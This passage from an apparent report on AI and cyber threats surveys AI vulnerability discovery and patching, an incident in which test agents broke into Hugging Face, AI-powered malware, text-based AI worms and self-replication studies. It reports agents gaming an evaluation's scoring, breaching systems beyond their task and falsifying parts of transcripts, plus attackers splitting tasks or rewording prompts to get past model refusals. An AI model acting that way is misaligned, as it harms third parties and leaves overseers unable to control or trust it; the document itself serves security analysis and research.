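Withholding a model gains more time than that, but still only months. In May, Cheng and colleagues predicted that models at the level of Mythos Preview would become widely available in six to 12 months. Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights after five and a half months, so the forecast was slightly too slow for attacks on simulated networks. In July, AISI estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones at hacking, and in December it found that this gap had broadly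 held. If the gap persists, an open-weight model about as good at hacking as GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in mid-November 2026, should appear between mid-March and mid-June 2027. AISI could check this by running the leading open-weight models on Zero Energy.

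## Project Glasswing and the forecast that zero-days will outpace patching

Withholding Claude Mythos Preview gave defenders some months to fix flaws before attackers had an equally capable model. Project Glasswing was Anthropic's programme for using that time. Its published figures are relevant to the common forecast that AI will find vulnerabilities faster than people can check them, fix them and install the fixes, and that attackers will exploit those still unpatched. According to CyberScoop, the Cloud Security Alliance, the SANS Institute and OWASP concluded that defenders are "likely to be overwhelmed" in the near term by attackers who use AI to find and exploit vulnerabilities.

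That wording is too vague to score, but the forecast depends on four assumptions that we can test:

- Finding flaws scales with spending, so anyone who buys more computing finds more of them.
- Fixing flaws does not, because it takes people who know the code.
- Attackers find the same flaws that defenders have found but not yet fixed.
- Attackers exploit those flaws before the fixes arrive.

Some official advice makes similar assumptions. In *Frontier AI* (2026), New Zealand's NCSC expects people to use AI heavily to search open-source software for flaws, because anyone can read the code. It also expects organisations to have less time to patch, and advises them to assume that attackers will get in.

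### From candidate to patch

Glasswing began in April 2026 with partners such as Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, plus more than 40 other organisations. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in usage credits for the model. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more members, many in power, water and healthcare.

The programme has two parts, and people often mix up the figures for each. Partners search their own software and mostly fix it in private. Anthropic searches open-source projects, many of which depend on volunteers, and publishes running totals on a dashboard.

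Claude reports each distinct crash or suspected flaw in open-source software as a candidate. One of six outside security firms then tries to reproduce it and judges how severe it is. If the flaw is real, the project's maintainers get a report, write a fix and publish it. Users still have to install the fix, and the dashboard does not track whether they do. Some maintainers prefer to receive everything at once, so Anthropic sends them reports that no outside firm has checked.

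In its first update, on 22 May, Anthropic announced that its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Its own open-source search had produced 23,019 candidates of all severities. Of these, Anthropic had "disclosed" 1,596 flaws in 281 projects, and maintainers had patched 97 (6%), according to totals quoted in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026). Coopersmith notes that "disclosed" means reported to maintainers, not made public. The 1,596 flaws came from Anthropic's own search, although the Cloud Security Alliance later described them as part of the partners' 10,000.

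Maintainers seem to have patched the worst flaws first. They had patched 75 of the 530 reported flaws rated high or critical (14%), but only 22 of the other 1,066 (2%). The reports also varied in quality, since 1,129 of the 1,596 were sent unchecked.

By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws in 680 projects, and maintainers had patched 629 of them (12%). Outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of the 37,966 candidate flaws and confirmed 6,009. Anthropic had reported only 1,862 flaws after this review, and it had sent the other 3,225 reports without it. Some of the confirmed flaws that it had not reported were duplicates, but Anthropic says it has many real ones that it lacks the capacity to report.

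The partners' totals are far larger and harder to interpret. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports, from Anthropic's October figures, that partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, compared with 5,500 from open-source scanning since April. More than 33,000 of these were rated high or critical. Anthropic had surveyed only some of its partners and expected the true impact to be at least five times higher. Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* adds that fewer than half of the surveyed partners disclosed how many flaws they had patched, so there is no public patch rate for the partners' findings.

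### Arrivals minus fixes

The first half of the forecast is a claim about a backlog, which changes according to a simple rule:

backlog at the end of the month = backlog at the start + newly found flaws − fixes

Suppose a large program contains 1,000 flaws that AI could find, and its developers can fix 40 a month. In one scenario, programmers keep adding flaws, so searchers find 100 every month. In the other, nobody adds flaws and searchers find 10% of the undiscovered ones each month, so they find 100 in the first month, 90 in the second and 81 in the third.

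| After | Backlog if discovery stays at 100 a month | Backlog if the supply runs down |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 360 | 229 |
| 12 months | 720 | 238 |
| 18 months | 1,080 | 130 |
| 24 months | 1,440 | 0 |

In the second version the backlog peaks at about 253 after nine months, then shrinks as discoveries fall below 40 a month. The two cases are hard to tell apart from early figures because the backlog grows quickly in both.

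A growing backlog doesn't necessarily mean growing danger, either. The flaws were in the program before anyone found them. In the second version, the developers have fixed 240 flaws after six months, so 760 remain, although the backlog has gone from zero to 229. The danger depends on how many of the unfixed flaws attackers know about. If they knew 2% of the original 1,000, they had 20 to choose from. If better AI means they know 10% of the remaining 760, they have 76, and the program is in more danger even though it has fewer flaws.

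### Why the patch rate looked so low in May

A patch rate is misleadingly low when most of the reports are recent. Suppose maintainers receive 100 reports on 1 March, 200 on 1 April and 400 on 1 May, and fix every flaw exactly 60 days later. On 22 May they have fixed only the 100 from March, or 14% of the total, but by 30 June they will have fixed all 700.

Anthropic gave this as one reason for its low patch count in May, and expected many more patches soon. It also thought it had missed some patches that maintainers released without announcing them. But it acknowledged that the overload was real, and some maintainers had asked it to slow down. It said serious flaws took two weeks on average to patch, but that average can only include flaws already patched, so it leaves out the slowest cases.

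By November, maintainers had had the May reports for more than five months. Even if all 629 patches in the November figures were for those 1,596 reports, which is unlikely, 61% of the reports would still have no known patch. Some of the unpatched reports were probably false alarms or duplicates, but recent reporting can no longer be the main reason for the missing patches.

The backlog of reported but unpatched flaws tripled over the same period, from 1,499 to 4,458. Anthropic's count of reports rose by about 650 a month, while its count of patches rose by about 100. At that pace, maintainers would need almost four years to clear the backlog even if no new reports arrived. The number of flaws they need to fix is smaller than the backlog, because many of the unchecked reports won't need a fix. Even so, the first half of the forecast looks right so far for open-source software.

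### Schneier's doubts and VulnCheck's audits

In June, the security writer Bruce Schneier welcomed the discoveries but found it odd that almost none of the flaws had been patched (Schneier 2026, *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*). He thought there was "something fishy about the data" and objected that Anthropic asked people to trust it without releasing details.

The delay explains part of what puzzled him. Secrecy is also reasonable, because details of an unfixed flaw would help attackers. Anthropic's compromise is a public ledger in which each finding first appears as a hash, a short code computed from the full description. Once Anthropic publishes the description, anyone can recompute the code and confirm that the text hasn't changed. But a hash can't show that a flaw is real or serious, so outsiders still have to take most of the findings on trust.

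Schneier also wrote that Mythos Preview is not better than other models at finding flaws. He gave no evidence for this in the post, and the claim is hard to reconcile with the Firefox results below. It is more plausible if he meant that earlier models were already good at finding flaws, as Epoch AI found.

Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, went through the ledger and found that it marked only 202 flaws as fixed by early September, or 0.8% of the 26,153 candidates (*The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, 2026). VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) puts the count at 217 in November, 15 more.

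These percentages make the programme look worse than it is, because most candidates had never reached a maintainer who could fix them. The ledger also seems to miss many fixes:

| | 22 May | Early September | 2 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Patched, according to the dashboard | 97 | 421 | 629 |
| Marked as fixed in the ledger | – | 202 | 217 |

Anthropic has not explained the gap between the last two rows. Some delay is expected, because it reveals the details of a flaw only when the disclosure window closes, normally about 45 days after a patch. But the dashboard already showed 421 patches in early September, so most of those windows should have closed by November. Garrity has also traced 442 published vulnerability records to Anthropic, which isn't a directly comparable figure but also suggests 217 is too low.

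His criticism of the severity ratings is stronger. Among findings that both Claude and the maintainers rated, Claude called 91.5% high or critical and the maintainers only 51.3%. Anthropic's own data from May show a similar gap. Of 1,752 flaws that Claude rated high or critical, reviewers confirmed 1,587 as real but only 1,094 (62%) as that severe. Counts of serious flaws that rely on Claude's ratings may therefore be too high by 50% or more.

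Garrity also questions how Anthropic can claim that 94.2% of its findings are "true positives" when the ledger marks 1,654 as duplicates and 419 as withdrawn. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports that Anthropic had not answered a request for comment by publication. However, Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines the rate. It covers only findings that outside firms reviewed, and it counts a flaw as real even if someone had already reported it or the maintainer doesn't intend to fix it. So the 94.2% is compatible with the duplicates, but it doesn't mean that 94.2% of the findings were new and worth fixing.

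Unchecked reports can be much less reliable. By early November, the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had assessed 25 unchecked reports, rejecting 19 and confirming six, all of low severity. Curl is only one project, but false alarms like these take time that maintainers could have spent on real flaws.

Reports of this kind may become more common. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) describes human review as the bottleneck. The company offers projects regular scans and sends the results straight to the maintainers. Garrity objects that this shifts the work of checking onto volunteers. Projects have to sign up, and Anthropic recommends the service only to those that already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws (*OSS Scanner*, 2026).

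### Firefox, Linux and who does the fixing

The assumption that discovery scales has held up well. Several partners told Anthropic that they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. Better models have helped as much as bigger budgets. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox’s security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser in two weeks. With Mythos Preview, Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities for a single release, Firefox 150.

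Firefox is also evidence that fixing can keep up. Mozilla, which has paid engineers who know the code, fixed more than ten times as many flaws as it had after the earlier search. Companies that fix their own code have been quick too. Anthropic's business customers used a public model, Claude Opus 4.7, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, while open-source maintainers had patched 97 of the flaws that Anthropic reported to them. Anthropic says this is largely because the companies were fixing code they own, whereas an outside report usually has to go through a disclosure process and then wait for a volunteer.

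Open-source projects can also fix flaws in large numbers. The NCSC's Richard Horne said in a November speech, reported by Martin, that the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in the previous month. He did not say how many of them AI had found or how many were serious. We also can't tell whether the backlog is shrinking without knowing how many new flaws came in that month.

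AI can also speed up patching. Many Glasswing partners use Mythos Preview to write patches, and Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announces $35 million in credits for open-source security work, including patching. People still need to check AI-written patches because they can introduce new flaws, as The Hacker News notes. Patches also protect only the users who install them, however many are released.

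The second assumption therefore holds for only some software. Patching is likely to fall furthest behind where volunteers maintain the code or customers are slow to update. A forecast about software in general does not capture this difference.

### Do attackers find the same flaws, and do the flaws run out?

The overlap between two searchers' findings also helps estimate how many flaws there are. Suppose a defender finds 100 flaws in a program, and an attacker searching independently finds 80, of which 20 are the same. The defender has found a quarter of the attacker's flaws, so the defender's 100 are probably about a quarter of all the flaws that such searches can find, which puts the total at roughly 400. If only two flaws were the same, the estimate would be 100 × 80 / 2 = 4,000.

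Fixing all 100 flaws takes away a quarter of the attacker's options in the first case, but only 2.5% in the second. The method assumes every flaw is equally easy to find, but both sides find the easy ones first, especially if they use similar models, so the estimate tends to be too low.

This creates a difficulty for the forecast. If attackers mostly find flaws that defenders already know about, slow patching is dangerous, but clearing the backlog would also leave many attackers without a flaw to use. If the supply of flaws is nearly endless, attackers will usually have others to use, so faster patching won't help much and defenders would do better to limit what an intruder can reach.

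The available evidence shows that defenders sometimes find the same flaws as one another, but not how often attackers find them too. Garrity found 18 flaws in the September ledger that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. If all 18 were among the 202 marked as fixed, they make up about 9% of that group. VulnCheck also describes a flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, that the security firm AISLE found and fixed well before Anthropic reported it. XBOW's duplicate reports on HackerOne are another example. These cases all involve overlap among defenders, because attackers rarely announce the flaws they find.

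The ledger's duplicates jumped from two in September to 1,654 in November. Anthropic defines a duplicate as a finding that turned out to be the same bug as another of its own, so the jump shows that its totals had counted some bugs more than once. Garrity read the jump as a sign that other people were finding the flaws while Anthropic sat on them, but duplicates defined this way are not evidence of such overlap.

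There is little sign yet that serious flaws are running out. Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. It also found a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. People and older tools had missed both despite years of searching. The Firefox results also suggest that each better model can find flaws the previous one missed.

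Anthropic's list of candidate flaws grew by about 3,100 between May and early September and by 11,800 in the following two months. Growth should have slowed if undiscovered flaws were running out, but it may have sped up because Anthropic was searching more projects. A fairer test would be to scan the same project repeatedly with the same model. If each scan found fewer serious flaws, including those in newly written code, patching would be making progress.

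### How many of these flaws attackers have used

By November, VulnCheck had evidence of attackers exploiting only two of the 442 flaws it credits Anthropic with finding, or 0.45%. One was in Ghost, a website publishing system, and the other was in the file server Rejetto. Todd also cites VulnCheck's finding that in the first half of 2026 attackers had exploited 14 of 1,061 flaws found by anyone using AI, roughly the same rate as for vulnerabilities overall.

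Garrity takes the low rate as evidence against Anthropic's warnings. The rate does suggest that most of these flaws are of little use to attackers, who need flaws they can reach on valuable targets. But it would also be low if Glasswing had succeeded and defenders had fixed the flaws before attackers could use them. Anthropic (2026) does not claim that much success, and wrote in October that Glasswing had not yet reduced cyber risk enough.

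The figures also cover only flaws that defenders found and published, while the forecast is largely about flaws that attackers find. A zero-day that a criminal finds with AI is counted only after someone detects an attack that uses it, and even then investigators may not learn that AI found it.

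## Autonomous and self-spreading attacks: the predictions and the Hugging Face break-in

AI might also take people out of the attack itself. People often run together three predictions about this:

- An AI system will break into a network and work its way through it without a person guiding the steps.
- Malware, meaning malicious software, will call on an AI model while it runs, for instance to write code that suits the machine it has reached.
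- A worm, meaning a program that copies itself from machine to machine, will use AI to work out a new attack for each machine it meets.

Any of these can happen without the others. For example, a ransomware program might use a model to write its ransom note but still need a criminal to install it on every machine.

OpenAI has planned for AI intrusions without human guidance since December 2023, when it first published its Preparedness Framework. At around the same time, *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues) proposed measuring and forecasting whether agents could acquire resources and copy themselves. The NCSC judged in 2025 that fully automated advanced attacks were unlikely before 2027. AI-powered worms have been predicted since at least March 2024, when IT Brew reported that the researchers behind a demonstration called Morris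 II expected them. *Ransomware 3.0* (Raz, Udeshi and colleagues, 2025) warned that programs posing as AI tools might carry hidden instructions for a model instead of finished malicious code. An earlier prototype, BlackMamba, used AI to write a keystroke recorder at runtime.

Only the NCSC gave a date, and nobody gave a numerical probability, so we can judge whether the predicted events happened but not how good the forecasts were.

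### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a platform where people share AI models and datasets. On 16 July 2026, its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced that an "autonomous AI agent system" had broken into part of its production systems. The company did not know which model was behind the attack, but said the attack fit the "agentic attacker" scenario the industry had been forecasting. Five days later, OpenAI disclosed that the agents were its own.

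OpenAI had been running ExploitGym, the test of known flaws on which Mythos Preview had clearly beaten Opus 4.6. It had switched off some safeguards to measure what its models could do. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, GPT-5.6 Sol took part, but most of the activity came from an internal research model that the company had trained to be persistent and did not intend to release. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone in a closed environment, but some reached the internet.

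METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents contacted each other on an improvised message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face. One agent acted as a coordinator, and METR estimates that it gave out about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active.

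METR traces the agents' motive to broken test questions. Some of the flaws in ExploitGym were impossible to exploit, so agents assigned to them could pass only by cheating. They worked out how to produce the correct answers within hours, but they assumed the scoring system would also check how they had obtained them, and spent days looking for ways to fool it. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, not to steal answers. As far as METR could tell, the scoring system did not check how answers were obtained, so the agents could have cheated successfully without attacking anyone. OpenAI puts more weight on the answers as a motive, saying the agents inferred that Hugging Face might host solutions to their tasks.

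Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran their own code on 41 of the server processes that handle datasets for Hugging Face. They took full control of at least one production machine, gained administrator access to a cluster of machines and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from a single server process to high-level access across several clusters in less than 13 hours. To do this, they used login details that users had left exposed online and flaws in Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face found no evidence that they had tampered with the public models or datasets on its platform.

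Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, with a system that uses language models to pick out real threats from routine security alerts. It then used AI agents to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events, which took hours instead of days. Commercial models refused to process the attack data, so the company used the open-weight model GLM-5.2. The company may still have been slow to detect the intrusion. The attacking agents had moved through its clusters over a weekend, and it has since arranged for serious alerts to reach staff within minutes on any day of the week.

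OpenAI took longer to realise that it was responsible. A monitoring tool had flagged activity from an earlier ExploitGym run on 27 June, but on-call staff decided that they did not need to stop the run. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. Another alert on 19 July led OpenAI to stop the tests. The next day, a week after the break-in had ended, the two companies found that they were looking at the same stolen credentials.

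METR's figures are approximate. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 very long transcripts to study. They left much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. The agents under investigation had also falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated. But METR's work isn't the only evidence for the main events, because Hugging Face had its own logs of the attack.

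### Whether the prediction came true

Fortune (2026) called the attack "the first significant autonomous AI hack". No person chose the target, planned the steps or approved them, so the break-in fulfils the prediction of an unguided intrusion. It also happened at a real company with working defences.

Nobody wanted this attack. The agents were assigned only to solve test problems and picked the victim themselves, which is more independence than the prediction required. Most people who made the prediction probably imagined an attacker sending an agent after a victim. But OpenAI had unintentionally given the agents resources that few criminals could match, including an unreleased model and enough computing power for tens of thousands of agents. The agents also tried other attacks that failed, so we can't tell from one success against one company how often they would succeed elsewhere.

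How a forecast is scored therefore depends on its wording. This case would fulfill a forecast that an AI system will carry out an intrusion without human guidance by the end of 2026, but not a forecast that criminals or spies will use an AI system to do so, because no criminal or spy was involved.

After the incident, OpenAI paused some of its training of advanced models for two weeks. It also built a test from ExploitGym's hardest tasks, with nearby systems as bait. Without its safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get into those systems in 56% of runs, while GPT-6 Astra never did. This suggests that developers can train models to behave better in such situations. It is weaker evidence about how Astra would behave outside a test, since a model that recognises a test may act differently.

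### Malware that calls on a model

In 2025 the security company ESET announced that it had found the first known AI-powered ransomware on VirusTotal, a site where people upload suspicious files. ESET named it PromptLock. On 3 September ESET added that the samples closely resembled the prototype that Raz and colleagues had built at New York University, which supported its view that PromptLock was a proof of concept and not a working criminal tool.

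The prototype contains written instructions instead of finished malicious code. It sends these to an open-weight model, which writes code to survey the machine and find valuable files. The model then writes more code to steal, encrypt or destroy them, along with a ransom note that refers to the victim's files. Because the code differs each time, security software that looks for known patterns is less likely to recognise it. The model seldom refuses, because it receives only one harmless-looking task at a time.

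Raz and colleagues assumed that the attacker had already got the program onto the victim's machine. They left out spreading to other machines, gaining higher permissions and evading security software. Their work therefore shows that a model can run the last part of an attack, after someone else has broken in.

Attackers were soon using the same idea. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) reported in November that attackers had used malware in active operations that called on AI to change its behaviour while running. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Enabled Malware Now Actively Deployed, Says Google* names two such malware families, PromptFlux and PromptSteal, and quotes Google as calling the approach "still nascent". These reports fulfil the prediction, but they don't show that AI made the attacks more successful.

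### What makes a worm spread

Worms did great damage long before they could use AI. In 1988 the 99-line Morris worm disabled a tenth of the internet, according to Urgent Communications' *Zero-click GenAI worm spreads malware, poisoning models*. In 2017 the WannaCry worm encrypted hundreds of thousands of systems within days and disrupted Britain's National Health Service. NotPetya followed later that year and caused over $10 billion in damage. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues point out in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) that WannaCry and NotPetya exploited the same vulnerability, for which a fix had been available for months.

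A worm keeps spreading only if each infected machine infects, on average, more than one other. Roughly:

new infections per infected machine = machines tried × share vulnerable × chance of success

Suppose each infected machine tries to infect 50 others, 4% of them are vulnerable, and an attack on a vulnerable machine works 60% of the time. Each infected machine then infects an average of 50 × 0.04 × 0.6 = 1.2 others. A hundred infected machines infect 120 more, those infect 144, and the twentieth generation has about 3,800. If owners patch half of the vulnerable machines, each infected machine infects an average of 50 × 0.02 × 0.6 = 0.6 others. A hundred infections then lead to 60 more, then 36, and the outbreak dies out after about 250 infections in total.

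Defenders can therefore stop the worm without patching everything. In this example, reducing the vulnerable share from 4% to just under 3.3% is enough. They can also clean infected machines faster, so that each one has time to try fewer others. Even if defenders do nothing, the average number of new infections per infected machine falls as the worm runs out of uninfected machines.

An AI worm could be harder to stop because it isn't limited to the exploits its makers put into it. Suppose another 8% of machines have other flaws that an AI could exploit, making 12% in all, but its attacks on vulnerable machines succeed only 25% of the time. Each infected machine then infects an average of 50 × 0.12 × 0.25 = 1.5 others. Patching half of the machines with the original flaw reduces that average only to 50 × 0.10 × 0.25 = 1.25, which is still above 1, so the worm keeps spreading.

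The speed of an outbreak also depends on how long each generation takes. Twenty generations take less than a day if each lasts an hour, but nearly three weeks if each lasts a day.

### Morris II and other worms made of text

Several "AI worms" are pieces of text that spread between AI systems. *Here Comes The AI Worm* (Cohen, Bitton and Nassi, 2024) demonstrated one called Morris II, after the 1988 Morris worm. It is an email that gets an AI email assistant to copy the worm's text into the messages it writes and add private details from the user's other emails. If another user's assistant stores one of these messages and later draws on it, that assistant can do the same.

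The researchers tested Morris II in a laboratory, using an assistant they had built and emails from the energy company Enron. It compromised a new assistant about once in every five emails that the assistants wrote. For Morris II to keep spreading, an infected assistant would therefore need to write more than five emails before someone noticed, provided that the recipients used similar assistants that weren't yet infected. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes a later version of the study, which followed the text through 20 steps. The text kept working nearly every time with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but its success rate fell to 64% with Gemini 1.5 Pro.

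Cohen and colleagues also built a filter that looks for suspicious similarities between a model's input and output. It caught every worm in their tests and wrongly flagged 1.5% of harmless messages.

More recent studies use agents, which can do more damage than an email assistant because they control tools and files. *AgentWorm* (2026) reports a 63% success rate across five models on OpenClaw, an agent platform, in tests on agents the researchers controlled. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) studies how such text can spread between platforms by staying in files that agents later reread.

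These worms are a real problem for companies that let AI systems read and send messages automatically. But they don't fulfil the prediction of an adaptive worm, because they infect AI systems rather than use AI to work out new ways to break into computers.

### Models that copy themselves

A worm that carries its own AI has to install the model on the machines it takes over. AISI's *RepliBench* divides self-replication into four abilities: obtaining a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), running it on new computers, getting money or computing power, and staying in place without humans regaining control. On 15 of the 20 groups of tasks, the best of the seven models tested had more than a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. A model can meet this low standard by succeeding on only 7% of single attempts. The models did well at renting servers but failed identity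 checks and struggled to set up lasting copies.

AISI tested the parts separately, so a model could pass them all and still fail to combine them. Air, Volkov and colleagues at Palisade Research tested the whole sequence in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026). The agent had to break into a server through a flaw in a web application, copy a model onto the server and get that copy to answer questions. The Claude and GPT models can't access their own weights, so they copied the open-weight model Qwen3.5-122B.

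| Model | Working copies, all runs | Success rate excluding refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 2 of 36 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 6 of 43 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 29 of 40 | 81% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 0 of 50 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 12 of 82 | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B (open-weight) | 9 of 124 | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B (open-weight) | 16 of 59 | 33% |

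The rise from 6% to 81% in nine months came from better system administration, not better hacking. All three Claude models took full control of the server in at least 97% of the runs they didn't refuse, but they differed in how well they could transfer the model and get it running. The rise is another example of general skills making AI more useful for attacks.

In a separate experiment, Qwen3.6-27B copied itself through a chain of servers in Canada, the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, starting from a single instruction. This shows that such a chain is possible, but not that it is reliable. At the model's 33% success rate in the main test, three successes in a row would happen about once in 27 tries.

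The servers were also easy targets. Each had one simple flaw and no defences, stored its login details where real web applications rarely do, and had hardware that could run a model. The researchers told the agent which server to attack. Air and colleagues note that AISI had seen no models spontaneously try to replicate in its evaluations, although success rates on its replication tests had risen from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025.

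### An adaptive worm in the laboratory

Guan and colleagues built the closest match to the predicted worm. It uses an open-weight model from 2025 that runs on a single graphics processor (GPU). They released the worm 15 times, for seven days each time, on an isolated network of 33 simulated machines, including Linux and Windows servers and small connected devices.

On average, the worm took full control of 23 machines and copied itself onto 20, over about five generations. Only 44% of its attempts to exploit a machine worked. Most of the failures came from errors in the code it wrote, but other copies kept trying the same machines. The worm also read published information about flaws that had become public after the model's training ended, and used it to take over machines in 41 of 67 attempts. This is worrying because many organisations take weeks or months to install a fix.

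The network was very favourable to the worm. Every machine had at least one planted flaw and could reach every other machine, and none had active defences. The worm took over a machine in 44% of its attempts and copied itself there 88% of the time, so about 39% of attempts led to a new copy. On a network where every machine is vulnerable, an infected machine therefore needs about three attempts on average to infect another. If only 4% were vulnerable, it would need about 65. The worm took around five days to reach half of the 33 machines, so defenders would probably have time to find it before it made that many attempts.

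The researchers had also written special tools to help the worm copy itself. In the main trials, its copies used a shared pool of GPUs, so they didn't need to install the model on infected machines. Guan and colleagues tested installing the model separately, and it worked in 69% of 32 attempts.

### Obstacles that older worms did not face

WannaCry could run on an ordinary office computer, but an AI worm needs access to a model. The weights of Qwen3.5-122B take up about 119 GB, and only a small fraction of servers on the internet have suitable GPUs. If every infected machine had to run the model itself and only one vulnerable machine in a hundred could do so, the average of 1.2 in the earlier example would fall to 0.012. Guan and colleagues partly avoid this problem by letting infected machines without GPUs send queries to infected machines that have them. Only five of their 33 machines had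 a GPU. Smaller models are also improving, and Qwen3.6-27B outperformed a model more than four times its size in Palisade's test.

A worm could use a commercial model over the internet instead, but then the provider could cut it off. OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face depended on OpenAI for access to their model, and by 25 July the company had stopped all use of that internal model. No company can cut off an open-weight model that runs on stolen machines. A worm that used commercial models could also steal other customers' access keys and switch to a new one whenever a provider blocked the last.

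AI worms also leave signs that a defender can notice, because they move a large model across a network, run it on someone else's GPU and scan for new targets. Guan and colleagues deliberately did not teach their worm to hide, so the obvious traces it left don't show how well a criminal's version could hide. But OpenAI's models scored only about 50% in Irregular's tests of evasion, which suggests that hiding is still difficult even for the best models. These signs help only if defenders are looking for them, though. Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for organisations to detect an intrusion, while their agents needed only 30 to 60 minutes to make a copy.

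Worms are also hard to control. The people who release one can't easily choose its victims or call it back, and an AI worm is less predictable because it devises its attacks as it goes. Guan and colleagues' worm sometimes rewrote its own code, so the team had to put its safety barriers where the worm couldn't reach them. Copies may also refuse to continue, as Qwen3.5-122B did in 78% of runs at the third step of one chain, although rewording the instructions can often get around such refusals.

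Most attackers have little reason to accept these problems. Criminals need to collect ransoms and spies want to stay hidden, so both would usually do better with agents they can direct, such as the agentic frameworks criminals already use. Someone who only wants to cause destruction would care less about control. A worm could also start by accident, if agents with the necessary skills copied themselves because it helped with some other task. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face for a reason nobody had foreseen, though they did not copy themselves onto its machines.

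## What attackers have been seen to do with AI

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without anyone wanting them to, but people who do want to break into networks were slower to hand the work to AI. Most of the attackers whom AI companies caught in 2025 were using AI to speed up familiar tasks. By the autumn of 2026, criminals and state-backed groups were using free software to run large parts of real intrusions. Forecasters need to know what caused the delay, because some causes could keep attackers behind for years and others could disappear within weeks.

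### Company threat reports in 2025

AI companies see some of what attackers do because attackers send requests to their models. In *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (January 2025), Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that government-backed hackers used Gemini to research targets, fix code and translate messages. The hackers became more productive, but Google did not see them develop new abilities. OpenAI reached much the same conclusion in October, writing that attackers "bolt AI onto old playbooks to move faster".

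Phishing emails try to trick people into revealing passwords or opening harmful files. Microsoft's *Digital Defense Report*, also from October 2025, reports a click rate of 54% for AI-automated phishing emails and 12% for standard ones. These figures match an experiment that Fred Heiding and colleagues published in 2024, in which emails by human experts also reached 54%. The AI did as well as a skilled person and saved that person's time, which fits what Google and OpenAI saw.

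Each company sees only the misuse it detects on its own products, so these reports leave out attackers who run open-weight models on their own computers. Google and OpenAI also had a commercial reason to conclude that their models gave attackers nothing new. In August 2025, Anthropic had already described a more ambitious criminal, who used its coding agent, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand money for keeping it private.

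### The espionage campaign of 2025

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed worked for the Chinese state had used Claude Code to spy on about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. The operators pretended to be a security firm testing its clients' defences, and split the attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own. Claude scanned networks, wrote exploits, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work, while people stepped in at four to six decision points per campaign.

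If that share refers to working time, a team has to do only 10–20% of the usual work on each target and can attack five to ten times as many. If it refers to the number of operations, the figure is much less significant, because ordinary scanning programs also carry out thousands of operations without a person.

Security researchers, including Kevin Beaumont, objected that Anthropic had published no technical traces that other defenders could use to check its account, and some suspected the account was marketing. But Anthropic also included details that don't flatter its model, reporting that only a few of the intrusions succeeded, that the group relied mostly on ordinary open-source tools, and that Claude sometimes reported passwords that didn't work. Later cases also make the account more plausible. *AI hacking frameworks are speeding up cyberattacks* (Otto, 2026) describes attacks that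 Italy's cybersecurity agency observed a year later, in which one AI agent assigned tasks and reviewed the results while five others did the work.

In this case, the attackers arguably did more with AI than tests would have suggested. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out shortly after Anthropic detected the campaign, had an 80% time horizon of only 16 minutes, and no model completed AISI's simulated company network until the following spring. The spies could use a model that couldn't finish an attack alone because they could check its work, correct its mistakes and move on to another target when it failed.

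### What RAND's test says about novices

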